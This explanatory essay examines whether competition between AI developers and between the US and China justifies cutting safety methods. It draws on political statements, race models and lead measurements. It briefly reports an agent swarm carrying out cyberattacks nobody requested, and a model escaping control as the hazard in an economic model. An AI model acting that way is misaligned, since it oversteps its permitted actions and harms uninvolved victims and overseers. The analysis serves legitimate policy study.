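# Does competition in AI justify dropping slower, safety-oriented development methods?

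## What is the urgency argument, and who makes it?

The urgency argument is that competition makes careful methods of building artificial intelligence too slow, so developers should shorten or drop them. American politicians and technologists have made versions of it since at least 2024, usually with China as the rival. In September 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies and the president of the United States openly disagreed about it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons: AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, among the victims. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, and Elon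 Musk of xAI signalled agreement (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). President Trump refused, saying the day after the essay appeared that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

A few terms recur throughout the dispute. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability, so it is naturally measured in months rather than points on a test. Misalignment, which Amodei saw in the swarm, means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Recursive self-improvement, his other worry, is a process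 in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Pacing, his remedy, means deliberately advancing AI capabilities more slowly than possible, but not stopping.

### What the careful methods are

Careful methods fall into three groups, and each costs time at a different point.

In testing before release, the developer holds back a finished model while staff or outsiders check whether it will, for example, help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Staged release is a variant that gives a few users the model early while everyone else waits. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that Firefox, the web browser, fixed more security bugs in one month with the model's help than in all of 2025.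 This is a company's account of its own product, but it illustrates how delaying release to most users can give software makers time to fix vulnerabilities.

A developer can also increase capability in small steps, training a model somewhat stronger than the last one and observing how it behaves before training the next. Unlike release testing, this slows the growth of capability in unreleased systems too. That difference matters if AI systems help develop their successors, because an unreleased model can do that work while its release tests are still running.

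The slowest method may be safety-first research, in which a developer learns how to understand or control a kind of system before scaling it up. This research needs something relevant to study. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because studying the models of the time would have been, he wrote, like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two could greatly lower the risk.

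Politicians who appeal to urgency rarely say which of these methods they would give up. Some argue instead against a moratorium, a complete halt that goes further than any of the careful methods. A good argument against a moratorium, or against a year of research before the next training run, does not by itself justify skipping three weeks of testing before a release.

### The five premises

The speakers in the September dispute mostly used the argument in fragments. Put together, it has five premises:

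1. A capable rival is close.
2. Being first matters greatly.
3. Careful methods cost enough time to change who wins.
4. The danger added by haste is smaller than the danger of losing.
5. No arrangement lets everyone slow down.

How close a rival is to the leader depends partly on drafting, the advantage a follower gains by staying close behind and copying the leader's outputs, methods or data. One form is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. On 8 September 2026, American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the units of data that models process) from American frontier models, according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

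The premise about time depends on how the lead compares with the safety tax, which is the time, compute, money or capability a developer gives up for a safety measure. If the leader is six months ahead and a round of tests takes six weeks, the tests use up about a quarter of the lead and the leader stays ahead. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that nobody knows the lead exactly and that delays add up over several generations of models, so each delay raises the chance of losing even if no single delay decides the outcome.

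Whether everyone could slow down depends on coordination. Under unilateral restraint, one developer or country slows down while its rivals remain free not to. A common rule limits speed or risk for all competitors at once. Where such a rule is available, everyone can be careful and still finish in roughly the same order.

The conclusion needs all five premises. If no capable rival is close, there is time to test. If coming second does little harm, the extra risk brings little benefit. If haste is more dangerous than losing, a hurried victory is worse than defeat. And if careful methods do not change who wins, dropping them adds danger and gains nothing, however terrible defeat would be. This last point is easy to miss because most public statements of the argument focus on how terrible defeat would be. Very high stakes make even a small change in the odds important, so careful methods need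 not affect the odds much for the argument to work, but they must still affect them.

### The national version

In the national version of the argument, the United States and China are competing for military and political power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, made this case in June 2024 in a book-length manuscript called *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter *the free world must prevail*, he argued that superintelligence (AI whose abilities exceed human thought) would confer a decisive economic and military advantage, that China was still in contention, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. Lawfare noted that he expected AI to match people at complex knowledge work as soon as 2027, and that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

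In a heading listed in an Aalborg University course outline, Aschenbrenner claims that maintaining a healthy lead "will be decisive for safety". This seems to mean that a country should hurry now so that it has time to be careful later, when the systems are more dangerous. This is probably the most serious form of the argument, because it treats the lead as time saved for careful work. Anyone who uses it is also committed to using that time for careful work at some point.

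Vice President JD Vance made the urgency argument at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He told the audience that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety" and that winning required building, from power plants to chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). He also said that not all concerns about safety "go out the window" (Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025). Vance was arguing about emphasis, and he did not name any test or practice that he wanted to abolish in either remark. That July, Trump presented a national "action plan" for AI and declared that America would win the race. *Trump is undermining his own 'action plan' for AI, experts say* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that scholars in the field believe the winner's capabilities will grow exponentially, so the loser can never catch up.

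Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described the stakes in the strongest terms. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he told an event in Washington that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, and indicated that the large American defence budget would not protect the country, according to Bloomberg. A week later he was calmer before a House committee. He testified that the administration wanted an "optimal growth rate" that took account of both innovation and security, but that it mattered a great deal whether the good guys or the bad guys had the technology (Yeni Safak, *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*).

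House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters on 15 September that the country could not have a moratorium on AI because "then we will lose our edge to China", with consequences for the security of every American family. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) adds that he rejected the idea of a transnational agency to regulate AI, which bears on whether any arrangement could slow everyone down. But he said companies that wanted to slow down should do so. Two days earlier, he had also accepted that AI needed "some guardrails", according to NDTV's *Trump Rejects Calls To Slow AI Development Amid Race With China*.

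Trump suggested that winning would itself help to address the dangers of AI, and he said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", Superville and Tang reported. If he is right on either count, haste is less dangerous relative to losing. But he also wrote on his social network that the United States was leading every other country "by a lot", which fits less easily with the premise that a rival is close. Republic World reproduced the post in *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*.

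Anthropic made a more detailed case for the national stakes four months before its chief executive, Amodei, published his essay asking for a slower pace. It argued that authoritarian governments have always depended on human enforcers to watch and punish people, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. A regime that controlled a frontier model could also deploy new military capabilities within weeks. If a Chinese laboratory had built something like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

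Anthropic also argued that China would be a less careful winner. Only three of thirteen top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models. If those figures are representative, losing to China would increase the danger of misuse as well as shift power. However, Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and the American government, which compared the models, is competing with China.

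The company asked for tighter chip export controls and action against distillation. It hoped these steps would widen the American lead, partly because it thought a close race would press companies on both sides to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to require them. It did not conclude that anyone should drop careful methods.

### The commercial version

In the commercial version of the argument, a company fears that a rival will win the customers, revenue and investment. Amodei described this pressure without defending it, writing that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, had given the Los Angeles Times a similar warning in 2025, saying that competition between countries or companies can create "dangerous incentives to cut corners on safety". The sums involved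 are large. Anthropic has confidentially submitted draft papers for a possible stock-market listing and xAI has raised $20 billion in a single funding round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

Commercial interest can also favour caution. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, replied to Amodei that a company faces massive liability if its product enables a truly damaging cyberattack. He wrote that a company frightened by its own unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending" that it needs anyone else's permission, The Straits Times reported.

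The urgency argument's two versions, one about rival companies and one about rival countries, are less closely linked than talk of a single "AI race" suggests. If Anthropic held back a model for three months and OpenAI did not, Anthropic might lose customers, but the United States would not lose its place to China as a result. A company that cites China as its reason for getting ahead of an American competitor therefore needs to explain how its own position affects the country's. The two versions also differ in how a common rule could be set. Congress could bind every American developer with one law, and Amodei noted that some forms of coordination among companies face legal obstacles and will need government support anyway. No legislature governs both the United States and China, so they would need an agreement, and each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

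### Positions against the argument

Opponents of the urgency argument disagree with one another. Those who want to pace the frontier accept much of it. Amodei agrees that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and he would have democratic countries slow down only as far as their present lead allows, as Kumari (2026) explained in *AI slow down*. But he disputes that haste is the smaller danger and that coordination is unachievable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Others want such a stop. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto described a spectrum of reactions to Amodei's first essay, with these people at one end and those who dismissed it as marketing before a share sale at the other. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing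 the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence and so induces others to race, while the safety standard it offers as an example remains "woefully inadequate".

Still others question whether "race" is the right description. Anthropic warned that the word suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won, whereas the company expects an ongoing contest for advantage. Chinese commentators have gone further. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the state-run Global Times, quoted the trade researcher Zhou Mi, who attributed the whole American debate to zero-sum thinking. Qi also reported the view of Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, that no company will really slow down and that each wants the others to do so while it keeps going. Ma meant this as a criticism of the American companies, but it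 is also a fair description of the coordination problem on which the urgency argument relies.

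## When does a race make it rational to cut safety work?

Cutting safety work makes sense for a developer when the extra chance of winning outweighs the extra risk of disaster. The value of winning depends on what would happen if the rival won instead. The calculation below combines these quantities using hypothetical numbers.

### A break-even calculation

Two developers are racing to build a very powerful AI system. One of them values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a safe win by its rival at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The developer doesn't mind which of them wins safely if *e* is 0, and considers a safe win by its rival as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

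With careful methods the developer wins half the time, and 10% of its wins end in disaster. With haste it wins 70% of the time, but 20% of its wins end in disaster. The rival's risk is 20% in both cases. The expected values are:

- Care: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 × (1 − *e*) = 0.45 + 0.40(1 − *e*)
- Haste: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 × (1 − *e*) = 0.56 + 0.24(1 − *e*)

Haste is better only if *e* is above about 0.31. A developer that would be fairly content to see its rival succeed safely should therefore stay careful, even though haste would make it more likely to win.

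The answer also depends on the other numbers. If haste raised the chance of winning only to 55%, care would be better at every value of *e* up to 1, because haste would give 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 and care gives 0.45. But if half of the rival's wins ended in disaster, haste would be better even at *e* = 0, because winning would keep a careless rival from building a dangerous system. So evidence about a rival's safety practices, such as the DeepSeek comparison that Anthropic cited, can matter as much as evidence about its intentions.

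So far the rival has stood still. Suppose it can hurry too, gaining the same 20 points if it hurries alone, and that its risk then rises from 20% to 30%. If both hurry, the odds return to even. With *e* at 0.6 for both sides, the results are:

| | Value to the developer | Value to its rival | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.61 | 0.58 | 15% |
| Only the developer hurries | 0.66 | 0.46 | 20% |
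| Only the rival hurries | 0.47 | 0.60 | 24% |
| Both hurry | 0.54 | 0.51 | 25% |

Each side does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, but if both hurry, both end up worse off than if both had been careful. This is called a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view to people who favour racing to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work), and disputes it. One of its objections is that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If that is right, a developer that decides to hurry should expect to end up in the bottom row of the table, and its real choice is between 0.61 and 0.54.

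The dilemma also depends on the inputs. At *e* = 0.2, neither side gains by hurrying while the other is careful, so mutual care is stable without an agreement. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, has sliders that let readers try their own estimates of the risk.

### Why more teams and more enmity raise the danger

Real developers have more than two options. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each of *n* teams can choose any level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Each team also has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so each unit of safety reduces a team's progress by one unit. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The payoffs are the same as above.

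The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, teams differ widely in skill, so skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. When μ is close to zero, skill hardly matters and the team that takes the fewest precautions wins.

Armstrong and his colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But the team was already going to win 1/*n* of the time, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives:

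- Safety level: *s* = μ/(*en*)
- Probability of disaster: 1 − μ/(*en*)

These formulas hold while μ is smaller than *en*. Once μ reaches *en*, every team chooses total safety.

With μ and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A team with many rivals seldom wins, so its own low safety standards seldom harm it, but it gains as much as before by lowering them. With two teams, halving the enmity *e* cuts the risk from 50% to zero, because overtaking the rival is then worth too little to justify any risk.

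Information can make disaster more likely, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners that an ignorant team lacks. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so the weakest teams take the most risk. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends only on its lead Δ over the second team, and is *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give a disaster probability of zero when no team knows any capabilities, even its own, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when all are public.

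However, Armstrong and colleagues found that public information can be less dangerous than private information when both μ and enmity are low. In a later model, presented in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads usually decide the race. Otherwise, rivals mainly learn how far apart they are and compete less.

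Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both rely on the idea that a lead allows more safety work, and the formula *s* = Δ/*e* also makes that idea precise. When *e* is 1, the leading team gives up its whole lead for safety, because the model includes no other worthwhile use for the lead. A real company could instead use its lead time to pull further ahead or launch a product.

*AI races*, an unpublished paper by Toby Ord, reportedly reaches the more hopeful conclusion that companies are unlikely to settle at very low levels of safety, because all of them would prefer some alternative. For example, they could draw lots to decide who drops out, or enforce an agreement to publish safety research. This seems right about what companies would prefer, but such agreements have to be enforceable, and the teams in Armstrong's model have no way to make an enforceable agreement.

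In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts the industry towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, each firm keeps racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita teach, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. A chief executive could therefore sincerely warn about AI and ask for regulation while still racing, without contradiction.

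In the same model, limiting firms' resources can make AGI more dangerous. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can improve safety because each firm has room for both safety and capability work. This suggests that a cap on computing power would not improve safety in every case.

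### How fast rivals would go, and what one of them can change

These models show the direction of the pressure but not its timing. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to add a timetable in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper follows three laboratories through a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

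Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5% and customers get the rest. Research has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace, and the total amount of compute doubles every six months. A large cut in research therefore causes a short delay. For example, halving the research share from 50% to 25% moves the end of the takeoff period from 18 months to 22.1 months. The slower laboratory also has more chips by the time it reaches each stage.

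The next part of the model is hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not already happened. Gan has in mind a misaligned system that escapes control. The hazard comes partly from using a powerful model and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both, and in his numbers a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. A laboratory that delays therefore reaches each stage with more safety knowledge, but it spends longer exposed to the systems it already has. If safety research did not reduce the hazard, delay would only add danger, and neither the laboratories nor a regulator would choose it.

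Finally, the three laboratories compete for a commercial prize that only one can win. Arriving early improves a laboratory's odds but does not guarantee that it wins. A laboratory that arrives a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three arrive together. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the stakes of all three.

A laboratory in this position slows down only if the danger it avoids is worth the wait. Gan measures this danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazard rates, which is about 1.39 over the whole takeoff at full speed. Racing laboratories accept another month of delay only if it cuts that figure by at least 0.083. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.0025 of this threshold, and another 0.005 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. The remaining 0.075 comes from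 the contest between laboratories. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, a cut of only 0.0025 is enough to justify another month, because no laboratory gains or loses a place when all of them wait.

The outcomes are far apart:

| Arrangement | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
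| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The unlimited common rule leaves only 0.06% of compute for capability research, which nearly halts it, so further progress comes mostly from growth in computing power. Few governments would impose that. The version with a year's delay is closer to what people usually mean by pacing, and it reduces the chance of catastrophe in one scenario from 75% to 47%.

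One laboratory acting alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If it drops to the 0.06% share while the other two respond as they please, they cut their shares only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A milder cut, to a share of 5% or 10%, also achieves less than a third of what the same limit would if it bound everyone.

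Still, cutting the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points is a lot for one company. But by Gan's formulas, the company that held back would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to roughly 1%. A company that cared about everyone's survival might accept that, but one that cared mainly about its own prospects would not, so a voluntary pledge to limit speed does not hold in the model.

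In Gan's model, if one laboratory shows slightly more restraint, its rivals slow down when the prize is large compared with what every surviving laboratory keeps anyway, and speed up when it is small. His baseline case is exactly on the boundary between the two. The Harris School of Public Policy account is more optimistic, holding that competitors should also slow down if a firm credibly commits to caution. Both results follow from assumptions about payoffs, so neither establishes how an actual competitor would react.

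Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. Since the accord sets no limit on speed, each laboratory has as much to gain from speeding up as before. In the model, if the audits led every laboratory to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the laboratories would respond by putting the remaining 75% of their compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%. The model does not cover how well the audits would work, but it suggests that laboratories would offset part of any safety gain by racing harder.

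Complete openness is a more surprising remedy in Gan's model. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would voluntarily slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out. The model also omits the help that publication would give foreign rivals, which is a serious omission for anyone who fears China more than a domestic competitor.

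All these figures rest on assumed inputs. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he describes them as a scenario. He also assumed that racing laboratories put half their compute into research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until they did. The model calculated the 69 months from these inputs.

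He reports that this procedure fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because then no strength of contest makes 50% research an equilibrium. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so rushing through it limits exposure. The procedure also fails if a year's pause at the start would leave the risk above about 49%. In his baseline, that pause cuts the risk to 40%.

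The remaining failure matters most for readers who are less worried about AI. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, laboratories go past 50% even without a contest, because they are impatient and count only their own share of the danger. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5% to 10%. He reasonably points out that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate, but someone who accepts the survey medians cannot use this calibration to blame the race on the prize. At 25%, which he offers as a cautious lower figure, a common rule still cuts the risk to 3.8%, and removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second.

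### When rivals can watch and respond

The laboratories in Gan's model choose a research share only once, whereas real companies watch one another and adjust. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* below 1. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk stays the same or grows as the leader moves further past the threshold.

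Profits grow at a rate α with a firm's own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If both firms drop from full speed to the safe speed *g*, each gives up some growth but also avoids some damage from the other, so slowing costs each of them (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that slows while its rival keeps racing pays the full (1 − *g*)α. What the firms do depends on how the effective hazard, a single measure of how dangerous racing is from the threshold onwards, compares with these two costs:

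- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- If it lies between the two costs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

Between the two costs, the outcome depends on what a firm expects its rival to do. In one worked example, a firm with a small lead slows to the safe speed until its rival catches up. If the rival races throughout, the slower firm earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. If the rival would pace once the two were level, slowing down is better. The claim that rivals "would never slow down" is therefore a claim about their strategy, and two firms that believe it of each other can make it true by racing, even though both would prefer to pace.

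When the hazard is high, a leader gains by slowing briefly, even against a rival that always races. David Sacks's advice that a company frightened by its own models should slow down without waiting for permission fits this case better than the others. But the analysis also finds that if safety starts far enough behind, the leader races forever even when its rival is willing to slow down, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave the leader exposed for too long.

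Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals may not learn for months that a company has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh found that, at intermediate hazard, firms can keep pacing themselves only if this lag is short enough, since a longer lag lets a cheater build a bigger lead before anyone reacts. They assumed that firms care only about their own lost profits in a disaster. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find it easier to pace themselves.

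*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models what happens if stopping is permanent. It opens with remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. In the model, if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops, and disaster is then certain.

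The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. If each strongly suspects that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, better monitoring can do harm at first, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before it stops itself. Even faster detection removes this harm. A verification scheme that is good but slow could therefore help less than its designers expect.

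### What people did in an experimental race

All of this assumes that players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed how people behaved in a simplified race. They recruited participants online and paired them to play companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players shared the prize.

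Choosing Unsafe more often raised a player's risk of a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the task. Only players who won or tied could have a setback. A player's risk was the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% risk.

The results did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. Their appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a separate task, did not predict their choices. The researchers later added the 10% group because their theoretical model predicted a bigger difference at low risk.

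In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the clearest predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's last move. When a player was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 80% to 90% higher if the opponent had just played Unsafe. People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with more unsafe play from those who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating any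 of these associations as causal, because each move depends on the whole history of the race.

The design limits what the experiment can show about laboratories. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment had no group without competition for comparison. A setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm people who had no part in the decision. In the researchers' simplified version of the game, always playing Unsafe was an equilibrium strategy for the groups with a maximum risk of 10% or 60%, so much of the unsafe play may have been a sensible response to the rules. Players could also see their opponent's last move, progress and accumulated risk. A laboratory sees little of this about a competitor's unreleased models, and it does not know its own risk to the nearest ten percentage points.

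The experiment does make it plausible that haste can spread from one competitor to another even when none of them particularly likes risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, firms facing the same level of hazard may race or go slowly depending on what each expects of the other. But these games leave out boards, legal liability and employees who can resign, any of which could make a company slower to copy a rival's unsafe move than a stranger playing online for a prize. Gan calculates that two laboratories would slow from 50% to 35% after a third holds back, but that result depends on the prize he assumes. Whether OpenAI would slow down if Anthropic did depends on what OpenAI's managers expect to lose.

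## How large are the leads, and would rivals overtake whoever slowed down?

How much a developer loses by slowing down depends on how far ahead it is and what its followers do next. By most estimates, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months, and the leading American laboratories are mostly within four months of one another. Followers advance partly by copying the leader, so if the leader slows down, they may slow down too.

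### Measuring a lead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests of ability) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A follower's lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's present score. On this measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.0 nearly eight months earlier.

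The analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The urgency argument depends on the lead itself, or forward-looking gap, which nobody can measure yet because it depends on how fast the follower improves from now on. If progress is steady, the two gaps are equal. A follower that runs short of chips will take longer to reach the leader's current level than the backward-looking gap implies, and one whose own AI systems begin to speed up its research will take less time.

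Epoch's use of public release dates adds another error. In a December 2026 analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. The writer therefore adds two months to the American lead, but this is a personal estimate.

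The lag also varies by skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the cyberattack skills of closed models with those of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025.

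However, AISI warned that this result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the big jump in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A later test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suggests that matching that jump will be harder. AISI and its American counterpart gave Kimi K3 41 vulnerabilities from Chrome's JavaScript engine to exploit. It beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

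Most estimates from late 2026 put the overall gap between American and Chinese models at six to nine months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half months across dozens of tests. In June, David Sacks put it at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The gap may have been widening by November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says that tighter rules on renting chips and new barriers to distillation could push it to nine months. At the time, the best Chinese model scored 47 on one widely used index and the best American model scored 65, although the index had recently changed its methods.

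### How a 2.7% gap can be a lead of months

By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Qi cited the figure in the Global Times as a sign that American anxiety was well founded.

The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese score. But the zero on this scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage gap to 1.6% without any change in the models. By the usual chess formula, a 39-point advantage means voters would prefer the American model about 56%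 of the time.

The 39-point lead amounts to about five months of progress at the recent American rate. The top American score rose by 98 points in the thirteen months after February 2025, when it was 1,405, or about 7.5 points a month. Users can therefore find two models nearly equal even though one country is months behind the other.

Epoch's index gives a similar result. Its best American model at the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154.0, and the best Chinese one, Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 8.7-point gap equals about seven and a half months of progress at that rate. The uncertainty is large, though, because the confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, which is almost a year of progress.

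Measuring a lead in points can also give a different result from measuring it in months. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and by 8 points, which would be about seven months at the usual rate of progress. One likely reason is that models improve in jumps. When a leader releases a much better model, the gap in points widens that day, but the backward-looking lag in months grows only as time passes. A leader that has just made a big jump is therefore further ahead than the lag in months suggests.

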